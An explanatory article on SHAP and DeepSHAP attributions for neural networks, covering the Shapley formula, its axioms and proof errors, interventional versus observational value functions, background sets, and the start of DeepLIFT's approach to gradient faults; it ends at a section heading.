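# SHAP and DeepSHAP attributions for neural networks: how they are computed, what they assume and how to read their signs

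## What is a SHAP value, and how does the Shapley formula produce it?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides one output of a machine-learning model among its input features. Suppose a bank's model gives a loan application a score of 0.7, and its average score is 0.5. SHAP assigns a number to each feature, such as the applicant's income or existing debts. Some of these numbers are positive and some are negative, and they add up to the difference of 0.2. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method and its name in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The method uses a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing out what a group earns together. The 2017 paper had more than 29,000 citations by October 2025, according to *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that rechecked the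 paper's theorems and found mistakes in one of them.

Exact SHAP values take a lot of computation for a large neural network, so Lundberg and Lee also proposed DeepSHAP, a fast approximation. It builds on DeepLIFT, an earlier method that passes credit backwards from a network's output, layer by layer, to its inputs. SHAP and DeepSHAP work on one input at a time, called the explained input, so a feature may get a large value for one loan applicant and a value near zero for another.

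### From features to scores

SHAP treats a neural network as a function f that takes a list of M numbers, the features x₁ to x_M, and returns one or more scores. The features might be the brightness of each pixel in an image, a patient's test results or the readings of a robot's sensors.

A neural network computes in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers from the layer below by learned weights, adds them up along with a constant (the bias), and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Without a nonlinear step, any stack of layers would reduce to one weighted sum, and the output would be easy to divide among the input features. The nonlinear step makes the effect of one feature depend on the others. For example, in a unit that computes ReLU(x₁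 + x₂ − 3), raising x₁ from 0 to 2 changes nothing if x₂ is 0, but raises the output from 0 to 2 if x₂ is 3. It is therefore unclear how much of that 2 to attribute to x₁.

A network that picks among classes (cat, dog, fox) or among actions ends with one raw score, or logit, for each option. A function named softmax then turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

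Here p_c is the probability of option c, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the options, so the probabilities add up to 1. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

SHAP divides a single number among the input features, so the user of a network with several outputs has to choose one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), takes f to be the logit of one target class. Other users divide the probability instead. The same feature of the same input will usually get a different SHAP value for the probability than for the logit, because softmax is nonlinear.

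### The formula, in two forms

Shapley's problem was how to share a payoff among people. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come to work. Each set of employees S is called a coalition, and the value function v gives the profit v(S) when that coalition comes to work. If the company knows the profit for every possible coalition, how should it divide the full day's profit among its employees?

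For a model, the features take the place of the employees, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. A trained network doesn't supply v, because it needs all M numbers as input, so someone has to decide what to give it in place of the missing ones. For now, we take v as given.

Start with no features known and add them one at a time, in some order. Each addition moves the output from its previous value to a new one, and this change is the feature's marginal contribution in that order. Put the features in a different order and the contributions may change. Shapley's answer is to average over every order. Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a short workshop paper that preceded the 2017 one, give this form of the formula, which in the notation used here reads:

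φᵢ = (1 / M!) × Σ_r [ v(B(r, i) ∪ {i}) − v(B(r, i)) ]

Here φᵢ (phi) is the Shapley value of feature i, and M! is M × (M − 1) × … × 1, the number of possible orders. The sum runs over every order r, and B(r, i) is the set of features that come before i in r. The sign ∪ joins two sets, so the bracket is the output just after feature i is added minus the output just before.

Many orders put the same set of features ahead of i, and the bracket is then the same for all of them. Collecting these repeats gives the second form:

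φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} ( |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ) × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all M features, and the sum now runs over every coalition S that leaves out feature i, including the empty one. |S| is the number of features in S. These features can arrive in |S|! orders before i, and the remaining M − |S| − 1 features can arrive in (M − |S| − 1)! orders after it. The product of these two numbers is the number of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Dividing it by M!, the total number of orders, gives the weight on S. (By convention, 0! is 1.) The weights add up to 1, so the Shapley value is a weighted average.

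When the value function comes from a model's output for a single input, φᵢ is the SHAP value of feature i for that input. The starting point, v(∅), is the output with no features known. In SHAP, this base value is the model's average output over a background set of comparison inputs.

### Two symptoms, then three pieces of evidence

Lundberg and Lee's toy example is a sickness score that is 0 for a patient with no symptoms, 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, and 2 for a patient with both. The input to explain is the patient with both symptoms. The two features can be added in two orders.

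| Order | Fever adds | Cough adds |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, then cough | 5 − 0 = +5 | 2 − 5 = −3 |
| Cough, then fever | 2 − 5 = −3 | 5 − 0 = +5 |
| Average | +1 | +1 |

Each symptom gets ½(5) + ½(2 − 5) = +1, and the two values add up to the score of 2. The +1 for cough is an average of two cases. Without a fever, the cough adds 5 to the score; with a fever, it subtracts 3. This patient has a fever, so only the second case applies, and curing the cough would raise the score from 2 to 5. Curing the fever instead would have the same effect. A positive SHAP value for a symptom therefore doesn't mean that the score would be lower without it.

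We can also calculate the Shapley value by splitting the value function into pieces, one for each coalition, and sharing each piece equally among the coalition's members. Shapley noted that any value function can be split this way, with a piece counting only if every member of its coalition is present. Fever alone is worth 5 and cough alone is worth 5, but both together are worth 2, so the piece for the pair is 2 − 5 − 5 = −8. Each symptom gets its own 5 plus half of −8, which is +1. A SHAP value therefore combines what a feature does alone with its share of every interaction it takes part in, and the single number does not show how much comes from each.

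An example with three features shows how the weights are applied. Aaron Fisher's *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* describes a hypothetical analyst who estimates the chance that a health-care worker has COVID-19 from three facts: no dry cough (A), a fever (B) and a positive nasal swab (C). With no facts, the estimate is 0.10. With one fact, it is 0.05 given A, 0.20 given B and 0.96 given C. With two, it is 0.15 given A and B, 0.93 given A and C, and 0.99 given B and C. With all three, it is 0.98. The table shows how much each fact changes the estimate in each of the six orders in which the facts can be added.

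| Order | No cough (A) | Fever (B) | Positive swab (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.83 |
| A, C, B | −0.05 | +0.05 | +0.88 |
| B, A, C | −0.05 | +0.10 | +0.83 |
| B, C, A | −0.01 | +0.10 | +0.79 |
| C, A, B | −0.03 | +0.05 | +0.86 |
| C, B, A | −0.01 | +0.03 | +0.86 |
| Average | −0.033 | +0.072 | +0.842 |

Every row, including the row of averages, adds up to 0.88, the difference between 0.10 and 0.98. The fever adds 0.10 when it comes first but 0.03 straight after the swab, because the estimate is already at 0.96 and has little room to rise. The subset form gives the same value for the fever. Its weights are ⅓ for the empty coalition, ⅙ for each single other fact and ⅓ for both others together, so the value is ⅓(0.10) + ⅙(0.10) + ⅙(0.03) + ⅓(0.05), or 0.072.

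### The properties behind the formula

The 2017 paper justifies averaging over orders, and weighting each order equally, with a list of properties that a fair division ought to have and a theorem that only this division has them all.

Local accuracy means that the base value plus all the attributions equals the model's output for the explained input. The property is also called additivity or, in game theory, efficiency. The Shapley formula satisfies it because the changes in any single order add up to v(N) − v(∅), and averaging over orders preserves that total. One referee, in NeurIPS's published reviews of *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), found requiring explanations to have this property "too restrictive".

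Missingness means that a feature absent from the explained input itself gets an attribution of zero. Ordinarily every feature is present, so the property doesn't constrain the attributions. Lundberg and Lee needed it to apply results about games to models.

Consistency compares two models. If feature i adds at least as much to every coalition in the second model as in the first, its attribution in the second model must not be lower. In symbols, if v′(S ∪ {i}) − v′(S) ≥ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for every S, then φᵢ(v′) ≥ φᵢ(v).

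Theorem 1 of the 2017 paper states that the Shapley values are the only additive attribution with all three properties. The mathematics comes from game theory. The *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics gives Shapley's own axioms as efficiency, symmetry and linearity. Symmetry means that renaming the players doesn't change how much each one gets. Linearity means that a player's share in the sum of two games is the sum of the player's shares in each. Linearity is convenient for proofs but hard to defend as a requirement of fairness. H. Peyton Young replaced it with a condition on marginal contributions, which Lundberg and Lee later renamed consistency. They cite Young's 1985 article, but his 1982 working paper, *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, already contained a version of the proof.

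Applying consistency in both directions shows that a player with the same marginal contributions in two games gets the same share in both, so a share can depend only on the player's own marginal contributions. In a game where every coalition is worth zero, symmetry and efficiency give everybody zero, so a player who never adds anything gets zero in every game. Young then breaks a general game into one-coalition pieces, like the 5, 5 and −8 of the sickness score, and shows by induction on the number of pieces that the shares must be Shapley's.

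That argument uses symmetry repeatedly. Lundberg and Lee's 2016 workshop paper listed symmetry among the assumptions, but the 2017 paper wrongly dropped it as redundant. The rule "always add the fever first, then the cough" shows why it is needed. The rule gives the fever +5 and the cough −3, which add up to 2, so it has local accuracy. It is also consistent, because each attribution is a single marginal contribution and grows when that contribution grows. Yet it is not the Shapley value, and it treats two interchangeable symptoms differently. Van Batenburg gives a two-feature counterexample of this sort. Fisher shows that any weighted average of the orders, with non-negative weights that sum to 1, satisfies the theorem's conditions as printed. Both trace the error to the same line of the proof, which swaps two features on the assumption that their names make no difference, and so assumes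 symmetry or something stronger.

Restoring symmetry, and applying it and consistency only to the features actually present, makes the Shapley value the only solution again; van Batenburg gives the full proof. The 2017 paper's claim that any method not based on Shapley values must break local accuracy or consistency still has to be dropped, because a method that uses a fixed order breaks neither.

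There can be good reasons to weight the orders unequally. Doctors nearly always examine a sore arm before ordering an X-ray, as Fisher points out, and an examination after the X-ray adds very little. Including the order doctors rarely use in the average makes the examination look less useful than it is. In the COVID-19 example, dropping the two orders that begin with the swab and averaging the other four raises the fever's value from 0.072 to 0.088. Equal weights are a choice, though a sensible default for someone with no view about the order in which information arrives.

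The formula printed in the 2017 paper also contains a misprint, which Lundberg and Lee later corrected in an errata document. The sum runs over coalitions that include feature i, but the weights are for coalitions that exclude it. For a patient with both symptoms, one of the weights would contain the factorial of −1, which is undefined. Even where the printed weights can be computed, they can be wrong. In van Batenburg's example with two present features, they give each feature ½, although the output to be divided between them is 2.

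### What the theorem takes as given

The theorem takes a value function v as given. If v changes, the same network and input get a different set of attributions, which is then the unique fair one under the theorem. Sarpong and Commey say the value function is often the most consequential choice in methods of this type.

The choice of v makes little visible difference in the sickness score, because a patient without a fever is an ordinary patient. It is less clear what an image without its 300th pixel is, or a loan application without an income. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as the model's expected output given the known features, so the absent features are drawn from their distribution given the known ones (the observational value function). To make the computation practical, they then assume that features are independent and draw the absent ones from the background set regardless of the known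 ones (the interventional value function). When features are correlated, the two value functions can give different attributions. Chen and colleagues warn that the axioms hold for whichever game v one picks, but the game's properties are not necessarily properties of the model. For example, under the observational value function, a feature that the model never uses can get a nonzero value if it is correlated with one that the model does use.

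The case where everything can be worked out on paper is the linear model, f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + w_M x_M, with absent features drawn from the background set regardless of the known ones. Adding feature i to a coalition replaces its average, E[xᵢ], with its actual value, xᵢ. Since the model is a plain sum, this changes the output by the same amount whatever else is in the coalition. All the marginal contributions of feature i are equal, so their average is too:

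φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ])

The base value is the model's average output, E[f(x)] = b + w₁E[x₁] + … + w_M E[x_M]. Lundberg and Lee give it as b alone, which is right only if the other terms sum to zero.

Suppose f(x) = 3 + 2x₁ − x₂, the two features average 1 and 4, and the input to be explained is x₁ = 3, x₂ = 2. The output is 3 + 6 − 2 = 7, and the average output is 3 + 2 − 4 = 1. The SHAP values are 2 × (3 − 1) = +4 and −1 × (2 − 4) = +2. Adding them to the average output gives 1 + 4 + 2 = 7, the model's output, whereas adding them to the intercept, b = 3, would give 9. The second feature has a negative weight but a positive SHAP value because its value of 2 is below its average of 4. A referee in 2017 was puzzled that SHAP doesn't just return the model's own weights when the model is already a simple sum of 0/1 features. The SHAP values differ from the weights because SHAP measures each feature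 from its average, which is seldom zero for a 0/1 feature.

### Why exact values are out of reach, and what Kernel SHAP does about it

For a nonlinear model, a feature's contribution can differ in every coalition, so in general the formula needs v(S) for all of them. Because each feature is either in or out, M features make 2^M coalitions: 1,024 for 10 features, about a million for 20, and roughly 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image. Computing v(S) for each coalition takes one run of the network per comparison input in the background set. Chen and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no shortcut is expected to work for every model. Exact shortcuts do exist for some kinds of model, such as the formula for linear models. Decision trees also allow exact values in reasonable computing time under the interventional value function. For deep networks, the fast methods,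 including DeepSHAP, are approximations.

Kernel SHAP can approximate Shapley values for any model because it only needs the model's outputs. It samples some coalitions, computes v(S) for each, and fits a simple additive model g(S), equal to φ₀ plus the φᵢ of every feature in S, by weighted least squares. The squared error on a coalition with |S| members has weight (M − 1) / ( C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ), where C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. Nearly empty and nearly full coalitions therefore count for more than medium-sized ones. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, so the fit has to match those two exactly, which guarantees additivity. If the regression included every coalition, its coefficients φᵢ would be the Shapley values. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) traces this result to work by Charnes and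 others in 1988. With a sample, the coefficients are estimates that approach the Shapley values as the sample grows.

The sickness score is small enough to run this regression by hand. The constraints are φ₀ = 0 and φ_fever + φ_cough = 2. The two one-symptom coalitions have equal weight, so the regression minimizes (5 − φ_fever)² + (5 − φ_cough)² under those constraints. That gives φ_fever = φ_cough = 1, as before. These are the exact Shapley values, but the additive model predicts a score of 1 for a patient with only one symptom, and the true score is 5. Additivity only requires the explanation to match the model when no features or all features are present.

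Fumagalli and colleagues compared the accuracy of eleven estimators of Shapley values with a realistic amount of computing, about 100 evaluations of v per feature. On a crime data set with 101 features, the mean squared error was 2.7 for simple averaging over sampled orders, 0.75 for LeverageSHAP (a refinement of Kernel SHAP) and 0.13 for their own OddSHAP, which had the best average rank over the eight problems tested. They also explain why an old technique, sampling each coalition together with its complement (the features it leaves out), improves Kernel SHAP. The part of v that takes the same value on a coalition and on its complement has no effect on Shapley values, and the pairing keeps it out of the estimates. Chen and colleagues had found that the paired version of Kernel SHAP converged fastest on problems with 10 and 79 features. On a problem with 280 features, methods that take more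 samples for the features whose contributions vary most converged faster.

For images even this is slow going. Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples in their test on pictures of handwritten digits.

### Do people divide credit the same way?

Lundberg and Lee supported the axioms with a small online study of people's intuitions on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They assumed that a good explanation of a model should agree with explanations from people who understand that model. In one setting, 30 people saw the sickness score and divided the output of 2 between fever and cough. In the other, 52 people read about three men who earned money according to the best score any of them achieved on a set of questions. The men got five, four and zero questions right, so together they earned $5, which participants divided among them.

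The Shapley values in the second case are $3, $2 and $0. The first man adds $5 if he comes before the second and only $1 if he comes after, which averages to $3. The second adds $4 if he comes before the first and nothing otherwise, which averages to $2. Lundberg and Lee compared the most common human answer in each setting with the output of SHAP, DeepLIFT and LIME (another method that fits a simple model around one prediction), and found much stronger agreement with SHAP. One NeurIPS referee called the match perfect.

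This is decent evidence that Shapley's rule strikes people as fair when they can see the whole game, but weak evidence for anything more. The most common answer may have been the choice of a minority, and the paper does not report the spread. In the sickness case, the symptoms are interchangeable and the total is 2, so a participant who split the total in half without considering coalitions would also give the SHAP answer. Participants also knew the rule that produced the output, whereas a person looking at SHAP values for a neural network does not. The study did not test whether the values would help such a person predict what the network does next or spot an error in it.

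The same referee objected that the two cases had been "chosen to favor SHAP", and offered one where intuition may go the other way. In this case, a unit in an image network has a ReLU and a negative bias, and its output is positive when a certain pattern is present and zero otherwise. For an image without the pattern, a person might well say that no pixel deserves any credit. In a two-pixel version, the unit computes ReLU(2a − 2b − 1), both pixels are 1 in the explained input, and 0 stands for an absent pixel. The output is 1 with only a present, and 0 with only b, both or neither. Pixel a therefore adds 1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, while pixel b adds nothing if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second. Averaging over the two orders gives SHAP values of +½ for a and −½ for b, even though the output is 0 for both this image and a blank one.

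## What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

A neural network needs a number for every feature, so someone has to choose a stand-in for each absent one. If the stand-in is zero, the attribution can depend on how the data are coded, because zero usually means something. In their survey of estimation algorithms, Chen and colleagues show this by explaining a linear model's output for a man. His gender gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, although the two versions of the model give every person the same output. The attributions differ because zero stands for a man in the first coding and a woman in the second, so the calculation compares him with a different person. Using each feature's average avoids this problem, but the average of a gender feature describes someone half male and half female, who doesn't appear in the data.

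### Three value functions

v(S) has three common definitions. In what follows, x is the input being explained, b is a baseline, x_S is the values of x on the features in S, and N∖S is the set of features outside S.

The single-baseline value function fills the gaps from one comparison input:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_{N∖S})

The network runs on a splice of the two inputs. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation*, write out the Shapley value for the case of two features:

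φ₁ = ½ [ f(x₁, b₂) − f(b₁, b₂) ] + ½ [ f(x₁, x₂) − f(b₁, x₂) ]

If x₁ equals b₁, both brackets are zero. A feature with the same value in the explained input and the baseline therefore gets an attribution of zero, even if the network's output depends strongly on it.

The interventional value function does the same for every baseline in a background set D and averages the outputs:

v(S) = (1 / |D|) × Σ_{b ∈ D} f(x_S, b_{N∖S})

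The SHAP values are the average of the single-baseline values over D. Averaging the baselines first and running the calculation once generally gives a different answer, which matters for DeepSHAP. Each splice takes all its absent features from the same row of D, so they keep their usual relations to one another and lose only their relation to the known features. Some methods instead draw each absent feature from a separate row, which can change the base value and therefore the total divided among the features. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives an example in which a model multiplies two features that are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. The base value is 0.5 with whole rows and 0.25 with separate draws.

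The observational value function is the average output over inputs that agree with the explained input on the known features:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Here X is a random input from the data distribution. Suppose a loan applicant's high income is known and their debts are absent. Under the interventional value function, the debts may come from any applicant in the background set. Under the observational one, they come from applicants with the same income.

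If the features are independent, income carries no information about debts, and both value functions give the same result, as Sundararajan and Najmi prove. Lundberg and Lee could therefore replace the observational function with the interventional one by assuming independence. By also assuming that the model is linear, they reduced the calculation to a single baseline made of feature averages. Kernel SHAP assumes independence but not linearity, so it computes interventional values even though its definition is observational.

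Features are rarely independent. For example, neighbouring pixels have similar colours, and people with high incomes can borrow more. If the goal is to compute observational values, the interventional ones are an approximation that gets worse as features become more correlated. But someone who wants the interventional values themselves doesn't need to assume independence.

### One model, two sets of values

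*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example of why the definition of absence matters. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂. In the data the two features are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half. For the input (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, so the attributions for the two features must sum to 0.5.

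| Known features | Interventional v(S) | Observational v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only where x₂ alone is known. The interventional value function still draws x₁ as 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the average output stays at 0.5. The observational one conditions on x₂ = 1, which implies that x₁ = 1, so the output is 1.

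In the interventional column, x₁ adds 0.5 in either order and x₂ adds nothing, so the SHAP values are 0.5 and 0. In the observational column, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25, and these values satisfy the theorem too.

The interventional calculation also had to run the model on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data. This is harmless for a model that just returns x₁, but it may not be for a neural network, because training doesn't ensure that the network gives sensible outputs for such inputs.

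### The case for ignoring correlations

For Janzing and colleagues, the answer of 0.5 and 0 is right, and the observational definition in the 2017 paper is a mistake. Their argument begins with what a SHAP value is for: it should tell us how the inputs of a program bring about its output. They separate a person's real features from the numbers someone types into the program. Whatever causes what in the person's life, the typed numbers cause the output. To measure the effect of a cause, we set it by hand and leave everything else alone. The computer scientist Judea Pearl's do-operator expresses this, and for a program it gives

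E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ] = E[ f(x_S, X_{N∖S}) ]

where Y is the program's output and the features outside S keep their ordinary joint distribution. This is the interventional value function. On this view, Lundberg and Lee's "approximation" was the right quantity all along, and researchers who try to bring the software closer to the 2017 definition are making it worse. The word "interventional" refers to interventions on the program's inputs. It doesn't promise that changing a person's actual income would have the same effect.

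Janzing and colleagues also tested linear models, taking the correct attribution to be the weight times the feature's difference from its average, wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]). They used simulated correlated data with three and with ten features, and small models built from smartphone sensor readings. In each case, the interventional values were closer to this target than the observational values were. This adds little to the argument, because the target is the formula for interventional SHAP values in a linear model, and anyone who prefers observational values would reject it as the standard.

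Sundararajan and Najmi give more weight to the axioms, including the requirement that a feature the model never uses gets a value of zero. Observational values don't guarantee this. They tested a linear model that predicts diabetes progression, trained on data from 442 patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the observational method gave nonzero values to the other seven too. Such values could lead someone auditing a model for fairness to conclude wrongly that it uses a particular feature.

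Observational values can also have misleading signs. In another of their examples, the model is f = 100x + y, and the data contain the inputs (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) equally often. Raising y from 0 to 1 always raises the output by 1. For the input (1, 0), the observational value of y is about +16.1, because y = 0 occurs only together with x = 1, which adds 100 to the output. For (1, 1), it is about −7.9. The interventional values of y are −0.67 for (1, 0) and +0.33 for (1, 1), which have the signs one would expect when the output increases with y.

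### The case against: inputs that never occur

Critics of the interventional choice object that splices tend to fall outside the data manifold, the small part of the input space that real data usually occupy. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a data set whose third feature is the product of the other two. If the explained input is (2, 3, 6) and the third value comes from another row, the model may have to process (2, 3, 1). The training data contain nothing like this, so the model's output may be arbitrary, and that output goes into the SHAP values. For images, a splice with a black baseline is a picture with random pixels blacked out. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes a classifier that tends to label such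 pictures "dog".

The SHAP values for a photograph of a dog would then depend partly on how the classifier handles black pixels, as *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* points out.

A dishonest developer can exploit the unrealistic inputs that Kernel SHAP creates by splicing examples together. Slack and others built models that discriminate on a protected feature when the input is realistic, but not when it is spliced. Kernel SHAP's explanations then made the models look fair. This is a problem for the view that interventional values describe what a program does, because here they describe what it does on inputs that nobody will submit.

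Splices can also distort the explanation of a model that was not built to deceive. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) tested this on simulated data in which the cause of each outlier was known. In an ordinary row, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden number, either 0 or 1. In an outlier, the first five features were readings of the opposite number. The model detected outliers with 100% accuracy, and Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features got the five largest values. A quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong with very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. The observational error rate was far lower throughout. Splicing a row of ones with a row of zeros produces a mixture that looks like an outlier, so the interventional method gave ordinary features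 credit for anomalies it had created. Because Frye and colleagues wrote the simulation, they could sample from the exact conditional distributions, which gave the observational method an advantage it would not have in practice.

Frye and colleagues' experiment with census data is harder to interpret. They trained a network to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when the person's recorded sex is flipped. The new network had the same accuracy and made the same prediction for over 98.5% of people. Averaged over the data, the interventional value for sex fell to zero, while the observational values stayed similar. Frye and colleagues conclude that the interventional method hides a remaining bias. Janzing and colleagues could reply that the zero is correct, because the new network ignores that input and gets the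 same information from other inputs.

The toy model shows why neither side is mistaken. If we replace f = x₁ with f = x₂, the new model agrees with the old one on every input that occurs, because the two features are always equal. The interventional values change from (0.5, 0) to (0, 0.5), while the observational values stay at 0.25 each. A developer who expects the features to differ one day, perhaps because a sensor might fail, needs to know which one the model uses. An auditor checking whether decisions correlate with a person's sex also needs to know about the proxies for it.

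### The price of respecting correlations

Kumar and colleagues call the decision a "catch-22". They share the objection to splices, but also object that observational values depend on which features are on the list. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and both are 1 in the explained input. The output is 1, the base value is 0.25, and each feature gets 0.375. Now add a feature C that is an exact copy of B. The observational value of A rises to about 0.417, while B and C get about 0.167 each, or 0.333 together. The model's behaviour hasn't changed, but A now comes after B or its copy in two-thirds of the orders instead of half. If B is a sensitive attribute and C a perfect proxy for it, two audits of the same model could produce different attributions because one listed C and the other didn't.

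Observational values are also much harder to compute. Each coalition needs its own conditional distribution. The obvious way to estimate it is to average over rows that exactly match the explained input on the coalition's features, but there are often too few such rows. For example, few people in any data set are exactly 5.879 feet tall. When every value in the explained input is unique, knowing any one feature identifies the row, and all the features get equal shares regardless of the model. Sundararajan and Najmi found that adding a tiny amount of noise to the diabetes data caused this. Accepting near matches helps, but the values then depend on how near a match has to be.

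By 2022 researchers had several other options, which Chen and colleagues survey. One is to assume that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution, which makes the calculation easy but can bias it badly if the assumption is wrong. Another is to train a generative model to fill in the absent features. A third is to train a surrogate, a second network that receives only the known features and predicts the original network's output. The surrogate's squared error is smallest when its prediction equals the observational v(S), so training it estimates the value function directly.

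Frye and colleagues compared the generative and surrogate approaches by how well v(S) predicted the model's full output from the known features. On handwritten digits, the mean squared error was 0.0121 for the surrogate, 0.0257 for the generative model and 0.0448 for interventional splicing. On a small drug-use data set, the surrogate's error was 0.0441, close to the calculated minimum of 0.0436. The surrogate therefore estimates observational values well. This isn't evidence against interventional values, which are meant to measure something else. A surrogate is also a second trained network, and its own errors can affect the explanation of the original model.

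### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that neither choice is best in general and that it should depend on the application. This seems right, because the two camps are often answering different questions.

Observational values suit someone who wants to learn about the data. For a perfect model, the observational v(S) is the true probability of the outcome given the features in S, so the SHAP values show how informative each feature is. This isn't guaranteed for a poor model. Frye and colleagues checked the interpretation on the drug-use data by training 1,024 models, one for every subset of ten features, to predict whether a person had taken LSD. The average gain in accuracy from adding a feature agreed with the observational values of a single model trained on all ten.

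Interventional values suit finding out what a model computes, for example when debugging it. Chen and colleagues' survey describes a mortality model that did not use body mass index. Observational values gave the index high importance anyway, because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model used. A developer tracing an error would waste time investigating body mass index.

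*Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) uses the interventional version for its extension of DeepSHAP, partly for this reason and partly because it is easier to estimate. This version also fits how DeepSHAP works, because DeepLIFT compares the network's activations for two complete inputs and interventional values are an average over such comparisons. DeepSHAP values therefore share the interventional definition of "absent", including its unrealistic splices.

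### The background set fixes the question

Using the interventional value function still requires choosing a background set. Kumar and colleagues describe SHAP values as answers to the question of why the output is f(x) rather than the average. That average is taken over the background set, so changing the set changes the question.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee show this with a network trained on US health survey data to predict whether a person will die within 15 years. They explained its output for a 74-year-old man using two different background sets. With a set drawn from everyone in the data, his age and gender had large attributions, because the set included many women and younger people. With a set of older men, gender no longer mattered, age mattered less and physical activity mattered much more. An epidemiologist would probably find the second explanation more useful, because they already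 know that a 74-year-old man has a higher risk of death than the average adult.

To make the choice less arbitrary, they suggest grouping the data by meaningful features that people can't change, such as age and gender, and using the group closest to the explained input as the background set. They divided the survey data into eight groups and tested the attributions for older men by replacing the highest-ranked features with the older men's averages. Attributions computed against the matching group predicted the changes in output much better than those computed against everyone. The test favours the matching group, because the replacement values come from that group, but it does confirm that the attributions answer the narrower question. A matched background set may also make splices more realistic, since a 74-year-old with another old man's blood pressure is a more plausible patient than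 one with a teenager's.

The same idea works with a single baseline. To explain why a bank refused someone a loan, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that shares the applicant's unchangeable features, such as age. Those features then get a value of exactly zero, and the explanation focuses on features the applicant could change.

A poorly chosen baseline can hide features that matter. Chen, Lundberg and Lee explained a network that classifies small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 with about 76% accuracy, using either one all-black image or 1,000 random training images as the baseline. With the black image, dark pixels got very little credit, even where they were an important part of the picture. This follows from the two-feature formula. Replacing a black pixel with a black pixel changes nothing, so the pixel gets no credit even if the network recognises the object by its black parts.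 With the 1,000 images, most baselines had some other colour in the same place, and the dark pixels got a substantial share. Chen, Lundberg and Lee judged by eye that these attributions were more sensible, which is weaker evidence than a measured comparison, but the formula shows the fault in the black baseline without relying on visual judgement.

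## How does DeepLIFT pass credit back through a network?

Even with a single baseline, the number of splices needed for exact Shapley values doubles with every added feature. DeepLIFT (Deep Learning Important FeaTures) uses no splices. It runs the network once on the explained input and once on the baseline, then passes the difference between the two outputs back to the features. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) proposed it in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* to fix two faults of gradients. Lundberg and Lee had noticed its connection with Shapley values a year earlier, when only a first version of DeepLIFT existed.

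### Where gradients fail

The gradient of the output with respect to a feature measures how fast the output changes when the feature changes slightly. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to train networks, finds the gradients for all features in one backward pass, which takes little computation. Many early attribution methods used these gradients directly, or multiplied each gradient by the value of its feature (gradient × input).

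The first fault of gradient methods is saturation. Suppose a network with two inputs computes h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂) and outputs y = 1 − h. The output is 0 when both inputs are 0, rises to 1 when either input reaches 1, and stays there if the inputs increase further. At i₁ = i₂ = 1 both gradients are therefore zero, so a gradient method gives no credit to either input, even though the two inputs alone determine the output. Methods that blank out one feature at a time also fail here, because resetting one input to 0 leaves the other to keep the output at 1. These methods also need a separate run of the network for each feature.

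The second fault is that a small change in an input can make its attribution jump when a ReLU crosses its threshold. A single ReLU with a bias of −10 computes y = max(0, x − 10). At x = 9.9 the gradient is 0, so gradient × input assigns 0 to x. At x = 10.1 the gradient is 1, so it assigns 10.1 to x and −10 to the bias, although the output is only 0.1.

### Differences, multipliers and a chain rule

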